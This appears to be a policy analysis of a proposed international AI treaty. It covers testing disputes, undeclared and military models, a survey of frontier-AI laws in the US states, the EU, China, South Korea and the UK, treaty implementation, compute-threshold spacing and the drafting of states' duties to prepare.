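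The default determines who gains from delay. If a missed deadline meant that the model was below the threshold, a developer could benefit from sending the testers incomplete files, and its government could benefit from refusing them visas. Continuing the freeze makes delay a burden on the side that controls the model. This is harsh when the Technical Body is late because it has too few testers, so the developer can ask for a provisional licence. The missed deadline doesn't start the licensing duty in other countries, because it isn't evidence of what the model can do. Negotiators may prefer a different default, but they should write one down, because the seabed two-year rule left governments arguing over what a missed deadline meant.

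The last sentence of paragraph 5 limits Annex A's rule that, while a third trial is under way, the parties must treat the model as having reached the capability. Without this limit, the rule could oblige every country to start licensing because two laboratories disagreed. Once there is a determination, the other parties have 30 days, which is enough time to activate an existing law but not to write one.

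### Secret, military and foreign models

Nobody will send a notice about a secret model, so another state must be able to start the process:

> (7) *Undeclared models.* Any Party may submit evidence that another Party has an undeclared model that may have reached a capability in Annex A. The other Party shall answer within five days. The Technical Body shall decide within 14 days whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the interim measures shall apply and the other Party shall allow testing. If that Party refuses, the Technical Body may decide on the evidence it has.

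The 14-day check protects developers from bad-faith accusations by a competitor's government. Refusing to allow testing should itself count as a breach, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do, and it would be unwise to start licensing worldwide on that basis alone.

Better evidence might come from intelligence agencies or employees. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that agencies can probably find those with about 10,000. They think clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult to detect. For smaller projects, and for work inside military bases, their draft relies partly on whistleblowers. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent whistleblowers from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum.

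Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models. Exempting them would leave out some of the most dangerous systems and encourage developers to work under defence contracts. But no defence ministry is likely to give a foreign institute a classified model with its safety refusals removed. As a compromise, the state could run the Annex A trial on its own premises, with foreign inspectors who see the participants' results and the logs but not the weights. The state could cheat by presenting a weaker model. Inspectors could reduce that risk by checking that the tested file has the same cryptographic fingerprint as the one in use, but only if the state gave them access to the system in use.

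A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, so drafters have to decide what it means for members when a model built in such a state crosses the threshold. If the company releases its model, institutes can test it without that state's help. A determination that the model has crossed the threshold could then start the licensing duty for members, which makes sense if the danger is that others will soon build similar models. But it would restrict the members' own companies because of a competitor the treaty cannot reach, and some governments would threaten to leave. Members could make the duty more acceptable by agreeing to deny the foreign company advanced chips and cloud computing.

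Scher and colleagues would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, and their provision on the use of force covers states outside the agreement. The parties would promise not to treat such force as aggression, but an outside state would have made no such promise. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence under the UN Charter permits an attack on a threat that is not yet imminent.

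It can even be unclear whether a state is outside a treaty. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave WHO, and Argentina soon followed. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, and the organization had confirmed neither departure by May 2026, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). If similar doubt arose during a dispute over whether a threshold had been crossed, testers would be unsure whether they had any right to see the model. Scher and colleagues deal with this better by requiring a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

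### A disputed test result, from notice to appeal

Suppose that State A hosts a developer and State B hosts its main competitor. Both have joined the treaty, and neither has a veto.

- **4 March 2031.** The developer tells State A's national authority that its new model gave novices unusual help with laboratory work in an internal test.
- **7 March.** State A notifies the Technical Body. The freeze begins, and the deadline for a determination is 5 July.
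- **20 June.** Two institutes report. In each trial, 15 of 100 people completed the tasks with internet search alone. In State C's trial, 23 of 100 people completed them with the model, an improvement of 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 19. The whole interval is below 20, so the model passes. In State B's trial, 34 of 100 people succeeded with the model. The improvement is 19 points and the interval runs from 7 to 31, so the model has reached the capability.
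- **15 August.** State D's institute reports the third trial, with 400 people in each group. The success rates are 15 and 33 per cent, an improvement of 18 points, and the interval runs from 12 to 24. Two of the three institutes have now found that the model reached the capability.
- **18 August.** The Technical Body makes its determination, and the licensing duty begins in State A.
- **1 September.** State A appeals on the last permitted day.
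- **17 September.** The licensing duty begins for every other party.
- **1 October.** The appeal panel has to decide by this date.

State A's first argument, that no trial measured an improvement of 20 points, should fail because under Annex A a model passes only if the whole interval is below 20. State A accepted that rule when it joined, and the appeal covers only faulty procedure and new evidence. Its second argument, that State B's institute wanted to hurt a competitor and coached the people who used the model, is a proper ground of appeal. If State A proved it, the panel could discard State B's trial, which would leave one result on each side and make another trial necessary.

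The freeze lasted 164 days before the determination. If the third trial had gone the other way, the model would have passed and the developer would have lost more than five months. The real delay could be longer, because eight weeks is optimistic for a trial with 800 people. Such delays are a substantial drawback, and a government with a large AI industry might refuse to join without a veto. But with a veto like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, State A could have cancelled the determination on 18 August. Under the conditional treaty, the split result in June could have left the institutes arguing about whether they had determined anything.

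The other parties had known since 7 March that the licensing duty might begin. Any party that waited for the determination before drafting a law had until 17 September to pass it.

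## Checking what national law already allows and how long the gaps take to fill

In the invented dispute over State A's model, the other parties' own licensing duty began 30 days after the determination. That is too little time to pass a law, so a government considering an AI treaty should find out early which powers its officials already hold and how long it would take to create the missing ones. As of December 2026, several governments can demand reports from frontier developers, and the European Commission can do considerably more. No major AI power appears to have a law for licensing training runs.

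### The powers a state needs on the first day

When a determination arrives, officials need legal authority to:

1. learn of a planned training run, from the developer or from the data centre that will host it
2. demand information, including unpublished test results
3. test the model, with its safety refusals removed if the treaty's protocol requires it
4. grant, refuse or attach conditions to a licence
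5. suspend training or release quickly, on incomplete evidence
6. impose penalties that matter to a company with billions in revenue
7. share trade secrets and security-sensitive results with the treaty body

They will probably need the power to suspend first, for the freeze that follows a notice.

For each power, a gap check should record the statute, the office that uses it, the companies it covers and the stage of development at which it applies. The stage is easy to get wrong. For example, officials may be unable to use a product-recall power to suspend a model that a company is still training or keeps for its own staff.

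### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Every covered developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

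If State A's developer had been in California, SB 53 would not have required it to report the internal test result, which suggested that the model gave novices unusual help with laboratory work. The sample treaty article would require a report within 24 hours. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers only catastrophic harm that has already happened, injury caused by stolen weights or a loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater risk. The state might learn of the test result from the next quarterly summary, or from the report that the developer publishes when it releases the model.

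The compute threshold is a second problem. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed, California encourages but does not require Anthropic to report incidents involving those models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. One provision resembles a licence, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act names no safety ground on which officials could reject it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Failing to report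 an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

New York has one advantage for treaty purposes. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the new office that receives the reports can write its own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this broad power with California's law, which grants nothing comparable. New York's Act specifically lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, so the state could probably require developers to report dangerous test results without a new statute.

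The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditors check whether a company has complied with the Act. They don't have to measure what its models can do, so a clean audit would not show that a model is below a capability threshold.

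None of the three laws lets officials test a model themselves, refuse permission to train it or order a developer to stop. The laws also make it hard to share incident reports internationally. California may pass them to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, has the same list, which omits foreign governments and treaty bodies. New York allows transfers to "other governmental entities". A lawyer might stretch that phrase to cover an international organisation, but it is safer to assume that reports would have to go through the federal government.

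### What Washington could do

The federal government has little to add yet. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president can sometimes find a reporting power in an old statute, but a successor can end the requirement in a day.

Trump's own approach has been voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment, compares the Accord with that committee's agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories "believe" that each company "should"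 adopt four layers of controls and audits, but they firmly promise only to meet regularly to establish standards. A treaty body could not treat the Accord as national law, because no official can enforce it.

Several bills would go further, but none had become law by late November, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The most developed is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a company's size. All developers above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents. Larger ones would also have to register, pass annual audits and report catastrophic risks from their models. This last duty should cover the alarming test result that SB 53 misses. The largest would also have to hire a federally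 licensed verifier with access at any time to their unredacted records.

The bill would also create a dormant power, which officials hold in advance but may use only after a stated trigger. This field badly needs such powers. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

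This power would be a poor fit for the sample treaty's freeze. State A's model stayed frozen for 164 days before the determination, but a provisional order followed by a final one lasts only 135, so the Secretary would have needed a new finding to cover the last 29 days. The treaty also freezes a model on a first sign of danger, while the bill requires a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A laboratory trial with harmless materials might show that a model helps novices without showing that a catastrophe is close.

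Anthropic's draft bill, which reached members of Congress in October, has a similar test and a slower procedure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today reported that the Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension.

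There is a decent argument for involving a judge, since a power to shut down an AI company's main product is open to political abuse, and a developer that trusts the process has less reason to hide a worrying result. But Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, and the bill's high bar for a suspension suits the companies it covers. The easiest way to make the statute work with a treaty would be to add a sentence making an international body's finding that the duty applies sufficient ground for a suspension. Otherwise American lawyers would still have to prove imminent catastrophe in court after that finding.

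Both proposals would also stop other federal agencies from suspending a model on these grounds. If Congress passed either one, it would have to amend the law before the United States joined a treaty with a wider duty to suspend. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, although more efficient training is a reason to lower it.

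An older Senate bill comes closest to a licence. As LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises it, nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, and violations would carry penalties of $1 million a day. The bill would control deployment but not training, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the programme ended while the treaty was still in force, the gap in national law would reopen.

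Mandatory testing can still be a weak constraint on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to evaluate their models on time.

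### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the checklist. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets that condition, or once the provider knows that it will. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the Commission can learn of a large training run before it ends. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent.

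The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as announced in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

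The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems this summer but did not change these powers. It also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps a treaty that would otherwise depend on market authorities in 27 countries.

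The remaining gaps are mostly about timing. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and it largely excludes research and development before that point. A company that trained a model in Frankfurt only for its own researchers could argue that the Commission had no power over it. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. The Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market, but a developer doesn't need a licence to begin a training run.

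EU law almost allows the Commission to share confidential information with a treaty body. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange such information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. A treaty body is not a regulator of another country, so the EU would want the treaty to authorise the exchange.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

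China regulates public AI services more tightly than the models behind them. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Officials can ask about training data and methods, and can order a company to suspend a service. These requirements are much closer to a licence than anything in American law. But the measures exclude research and development that doesn't serve the public in China, and they set no capability or compute threshold, so a laboratory could train a model far beyond the frontier without needing approval under them. China's data security and state secrets laws would also make it difficult to share results with a foreign body without Beijing's approval.

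South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry, which can investigate and order corrections. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period before collecting fines. Korean officials would have a legal basis for a first request, but little leverage if a large foreign company refused.

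The British position is nearly the reverse. The AI Security Institute has some of the world's best testers and has examined the most capable American models, but it relies on the companies' agreement to do so. The United Kingdom appears to have no statute that obliges a developer to hand over a model. This gap has mattered little while companies cooperate, but it would matter a good deal if a treaty required a test that a developer did not want.

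| Place | Who is covered | Powers in December 2026 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, quarterly risk summaries, penalties | Notice of runs, testing, licence, suspension, sharing abroad |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Registration, 72-hour incident reports, rulemaking, penalties | Testing, licence, suspension; doubtful basis for sharing abroad |
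| Illinois (from January 2027) | The same thresholds | Registration, 72-hour incident reports, penalties; outside audits from 2028 | Testing, licence, suspension, sharing abroad |
| US federal government | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary commitments and testing | No frontier AI statute for any of the seven powers |
| European Union | General-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notice, information, testing, restriction or recall, large fines | Licence, purely internal models, military models, sharing with a treaty body |
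| China | Mainly generative AI services for the public | Registration and assessment before launch, information, suspension of services | Training runs, internal models, sharing abroad |
| South Korea | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Risk reports, investigations, corrective orders, small fines | Licence, strong penalties, sharing with a treaty body |
| United Kingdom | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary testing | No frontier AI statute for any of the seven powers |

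### How a treaty takes effect at home

A treaty could fill some of these gaps by itself if national courts and officials could apply it directly. Lawyers say such a treaty has direct effect or, in the United States, that it is "self-executing". The licensing sentence almost certainly wouldn't bind American companies from the day of ratification, even though the US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land.

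The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Four years earlier, the International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. One of them was José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to carry out the ruling. But it held, by six votes to three, that the treaties behind the ruling were not themselves law that American courts could enforce, and that the president could not make them so on his own. Congress had not passed a law to carry out the ruling when Texas executed Medellín that August.

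The case for giving the licensing sentence direct effect is weaker than it was for the treaties in *Medellín*, because the sentence leaves so much for each state to decide. A president who received a determination could not rely on the treaty alone to order a company to stop training. The United States breached the Chemical Weapons Convention in the same way, by passing its implementing statute late.

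Congress could avoid the gap by approving the agreement and creating the national powers, including the licence, in a single law. It does this with most trade agreements, which pass both houses as ordinary legislation instead of needing a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some senators would object that a commitment this important deserves a treaty vote, but this method solves the timing problem better than a promise to legislate later.

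The statute has to be specific. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, giving the rival a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Most of the justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault of the kind states normally prosecute. They did not overturn *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 precedent under which Congress may pass laws to implement a valid treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power to.

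*Bond* is a smaller obstacle for AI than it first seems, because training a frontier model is a large commercial activity that crosses state lines, and Congress can regulate it without relying on a treaty. The case mainly shows the risk of copying a treaty's broad definitions into a statute and hoping that courts will apply them to unexpected facts.

Federalism causes a more practical difficulty. Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, as the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997). The federal government therefore couldn't appoint California's Office of Emergency Services as its national authority without the state's consent. It would need a federal office, or the states' consent. The state laws also may not last. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on risk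 disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. If a federal act displaced the state duties on the day it passed, but its own duties began a year later, the United States would be worse prepared in the meantime.

Agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, and EU courts can apply a provision directly if it is clear, precise and unconditional. A ban on training above a stated number of FLOP might qualify, but a duty to set up a licensing system would not. A serious AI treaty would probably touch on defence, so each member state might also have to ratify it. South Korea's constitution gives ratified treaties the force of domestic law, but the country would still have to designate an authority to receive licence applications. In the United Kingdom, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal rights until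 Parliament legislates. China's constitution has no general rule on whether treaties take effect in domestic law, so a foreign negotiator should ask which Chinese law would implement each article.

### How long the missing laws take

Recent AI laws give a rough idea of lead time:

| Law | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 months |
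| New York RAISE Act | Passed by the legislature, June 2025 | In force, January 2027 | About 18 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | First audits due, from January 2028 | 18 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposed, April 2021 | Model rules enforceable, August 2026 | 63 months |
| EU AI Omnibus | Proposed, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |

California's 12-month figure understates how long the process took. Its legislators had already spent most of 2024 on a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The process took almost two years from the introduction of that bill, and the resulting law requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The New York figure leaves out the months before the legislature voted. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor then signed the bill in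 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

The EU's 63 months, by contrast, overstate the time needed. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators settled those only in December 2023. The Commission could enforce them about 32 months later. The Omnibus moved much faster because it amended an existing act. Digital Policy Alert dates the proposal to 19 November 2025 and the final adoption to 29 June 2026. A country that passes a basic AI statute early can probably add treaty powers to it in months.

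Writing the rules needed to carry out a law may take longer than passing it. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. The deadline would be useful, but the delay under the cyberattack law suggests that the department may miss it.

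None of these laws creates a licence for training, which would also need technical criteria, qualified assessors and an appeals process. Two years is a reasonable estimate for a reporting law if the government wants one. Three years is more realistic for licensing and testing, and is close to the 34 months by which American industry declarations were late under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government with a divided legislature should allow more time.

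### Spacing the preparation and action thresholds

A treaty can turn lead time into a distance between two compute thresholds. Suppose the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a state needs *L* years to prepare. Over *L* years the frontier grows by *g* multiplied by itself *L* times. To give the state enough warning, the preparation threshold must lie below the action threshold by that factor:

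preparation threshold = action threshold ÷ *g*^*L*

An earlier Epoch AI study, Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, put growth at between four and five times a year. With *g* at 4.5, two years of lead time needs a gap of about 20 and three years a gap of about 91. The newest estimate, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* updated on 5 November 2026, is a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020. The gaps then widen to 25 and 125. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6:

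| Lead time | *g* = 4 | *g* = 4.5 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 years | 16 | 20 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 years | 64 | 91 | 125 | 216 |

The uncertainty about growth is tolerable. If drafters choose a 25-fold gap and compute grows sixfold each year, states get about 22 months instead of the 24 they would get at fivefold growth. If it grows fourfold, they get 28. A mistake about lead time matters more, since a state that needs three years and plans for two is a year short.

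Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. On the generous assumption that nobody has trained anything larger since, an action threshold of 10^27 would be about five months away. One of 10^28 would be about 22 months away, but Grok 4 already exceeds its three-year preparation threshold of 8 × 10^25. To leave three full years from Grok 4, negotiators would have to set the action threshold above 6 × 10^28, far higher than any of the draft treaties would allow. For the 10^25 FLOP in the sample definition, the preparation threshold would be 8 × 10^22, which GPT-3 passed in 2020.

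If an action threshold is near today's frontier, states already need to be preparing, so the treaty should start the preparatory duty on the day it binds a state. A separate preparation threshold is useful only for restrictions that negotiators expect to need several years from now.

The rule assumes that past growth continues, but there are reasons to expect a slowdown. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a 125-fold gap would take nearly four years to close rather than three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* adds that the leading companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. If growth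 slows, states that follow the rule will prepare too early. Passing a reporting law early costs little, but staffing an evaluation laboratory early costs more because the evaluators would sit idle.

States would have less time to prepare if growth accelerated or jumped suddenly. The growth rate is a trend across many models, and a single company with a new data centre could pass both thresholds in one training run. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's figures, so planning and electricity records may give some warning, although Finke's fastest example took only four months.

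The rule also doesn't measure capability directly. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model with that ability could arrive well before anyone reached the action threshold. Two years' warning would then require a 225-fold gap, measured in today's compute, because the yearly factor would rise from 5 to 15 (5 × 3), and 15² is 225.

Drafters could instead set two scores on a capability index, far enough apart to give states the warning they need. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, two years' warning would need a gap of 28 points, and three years' warning a gap of 42. But non-reasoning models gained only about 6 points a year. A negotiator who relied on the slower rate in the summer of 2024 would have chosen a gap of 12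 points for two years' warning, and states would have had about ten months.

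## Writing the duty to prepare into the text

A duty to prepare that starts on the treaty's first day can still start too late, because national laws take years and a company may give only a few months' notice of the training run that crosses the threshold. Drafters can require states to have a few core powers in place before joining and the rest by fixed dates. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues more generally that, long before a model crosses a threshold, a state needs to know who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Existing draft AI treaties leave most of this open.

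### What the existing drafts leave out

The fullest plan for reaching an AI treaty in steps is an appendix to the draft by Scher and colleagues, who offer it as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. It has six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin tracking AI chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly disclosures about high-consequence AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
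3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They apply the solutions and build it safely.

Starting with disclosure is sensible, because governments can practise it before they trust each other. But the plan has no dates, no event that moves the parties from one stage to the next, and no stage at which anyone passes a national law. The lack of a law would cause trouble as early as stage two, since the US government cannot notify China of a private training run it has not heard about. A separate appendix suggests that governments arrange confidential information-sharing with AI companies now, but a company could decline if no law required it to take part.

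The draft treaty contains one express duty to legislate. Under Article IX, each party "creates or empowers" a domestic agency and amends its statutes as necessary to penalise forbidden research. Article IV, which bans large training runs, contains no such duty. A reluctant state could argue, as India did over patents, that the drafters would have required legislation expressly if they had wanted it. The argument is weak, because a government can hardly ban private training without a law, but an express duty in Article IV would have prevented it. The draft's clearest preparatory deadline gives each party 120 days from entry into force to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities and register them. No article covers ratification or entry into force, however, so it is unclear when the 120 days would begin.

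Miotti's draft has more on national regulation, but in looser terms. Each state "undertakes to implement comprehensive regulations" to monitor AI development, and must report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. Under Article XI, each state also "accepts the responsibility" to regulate developers whose work could threaten national or global security. The draft sets no date for these duties and names no national authority. The parties would only negotiate about creating an international agency, so at first there might be nobody to notice if a state failed to pass the necessary laws.

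Scholefield and colleagues offer recommendations rather than treaty text, and they place much of the preparation outside the treaty. They argue that governments could already require cloud companies to identify their customers and AI companies to report incidents. Under the treaty, cloud companies would report their customers' use of computation to "a designated authority", but the recommendations don't specify who would designate it or by when. They make states ultimately responsible for pausing development but don't oblige them to acquire the power to do so beforehand.

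### Verbs and qualifiers

In December 2015 a single verb delayed the adoption of the Paris climate agreement. The final text obliged rich countries with "shall" to cut emissions across their economies, where the American delegation had expected "should". A binding target might have needed the Senate's approval, so the secretariat changed the word and called it a technical correction. The wording of a preparatory duty deserves the same attention:

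| Wording | What it obliges a state to do | How a reluctant state might use it |
|---|---|---|
| "shall adopt" | Pass the law | Pass it late if the clause has no date, or repeal it later |
| "shall take the necessary measures" | Do whatever the aim requires, including legislating if nothing else works | Decide that guidance to companies is enough |
| "undertakes to" | Keep a binding promise | Argue that courts and officials have nothing to apply until parliament acts |
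| "shall endeavour to" | Make a genuine effort | Introduce a bill and let it lapse |
| "as appropriate" | Very little, because the state judges what is appropriate | Decide that a country without developers needs no law |
| "in accordance with its constitutional processes" | Perform the whole duty by its own procedure | Present a slow procedure as an excuse |

"Undertakes to" is strong enough wording for a duty to legislate, but it needs a deadline. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice treated "undertake" as a formal promise, not a mere aspiration. In *Medellín*, the US Supreme Court read "undertakes to comply" in the UN Charter as a commitment to future action by the political branches, which American courts could not enforce on their own. The two readings are compatible because a treaty can bind a state without yet binding a company.

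The least harmful qualifier is "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which appears in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It governs how a state legislates but leaves the duty to legislate intact. "As appropriate" is the qualifier to resist. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity attaches "as far as possible and as appropriate" to many of its duties, which makes a breach hard to prove.

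The phrase "shall adopt or maintain measures" in the Council of Europe's AI convention is worth copying. According to LexBlog, the convention's parties must do this in a manner suited to their domestic legal systems. The words "or maintain" mean that a state with a good law doesn't have to pass another, and they also make it harder for that state to repeal the law it has.

Tense can matter too. Scher and colleagues write their duties in the present tense, while the parallel Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* uses "shall create or empower" and "shall enact or amend". A tribunal would probably read both as binding, and French treaties routinely impose duties in the present tense, but in English "shall" avoids a dispute over whether the duty binds.

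### Requiring a law and an office

The most direct technique is a duty to legislate by a date:

> Each Party shall, within 18 months after this Agreement enters into force for that Party, adopt or maintain the laws and regulations needed to carry out this Agreement, including powers to require reports, test models, and license and suspend training.

This is a duty of result. Naming the powers prevents a state from complying with a one-page act that repeats the treaty. The clause includes "and regulations" because a statute may be unusable until officials have written the rules under it. The words "for it" give every late joiner a fresh 18 months, which is generous to a country that joins just as a model nears the threshold. Compliance mostly takes parliamentary time. States usually fail by missing the deadline, so the treaty also needs a rule for what happens if a model crosses the threshold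 before a state's law is ready.

An office is much easier to obtain than a law:

> Each Party shall name a national authority when it ratifies this Agreement and give it the legal powers, staff and budget to carry out its tasks. The staff shall include a contact who can act at any hour.

Naming the authority costs almost nothing, but staffing and running it costs money every year, and governments tend to neglect to fund it properly, as they have with the chemical weapons authorities. An authority with no staff may be worse than none, because other governments will send it urgent warnings and assume that someone has read them. A yearly statement of the authority's budget and number of technical staff would at least make any neglect visible.

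### Powers for use below the threshold

Reports have to start before anything dangerous exists:

> Each Party shall require developers and data-centre operators to report any training run planned above 10^24 FLOP at least 30 days before it begins. Every six months, each Party shall send the Technical Body a summary, even if there were no such runs, and name the law under which it collected the information.

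A government can't use the thresholds in companies' own safety policies instead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* notes that these differ substantially between developers and nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. The burden on companies is modest at this level, though they will worry about revealing their plans to competitors. The usual failure is that officials never ask the companies and their country files an empty report, so the clause requires each party to name the law it relied on.

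Scher and colleagues go much further. They would require each state to update a register of large chip clusters every 90 days and to give 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. These requirements would suit a treaty that bans large training runs from the start, but they are probably too much for one whose main duties may be years away.

A dormant power settles the politics of licensing in advance:

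> Each Party shall adopt a law that prohibits the training covered by this Agreement without a licence. The prohibition shall take effect, without further legislation, when a determination obliges that Party to require licences, and shall end when that obligation ends.

Parliament has to vote for a power that may stay unused for a decade, and supporters will struggle to explain the urgency. Some constitutions also limit how far a foreign body's decision can activate a domestic law. In those countries, the statute could require a minister to issue the activating order within five days. Unused laws also tend to become outdated as staff leave, application forms refer to an office that no longer exists, and the statute's definition stops matching the treaty's. Parliament should therefore review the law every two years, even if nobody has used it.

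A preparation threshold can start the expensive work later:

> Within 60 days of a finding that a model has reached the preparation threshold, each Party shall appoint licensing staff, publish application forms and secure access to qualified testers.

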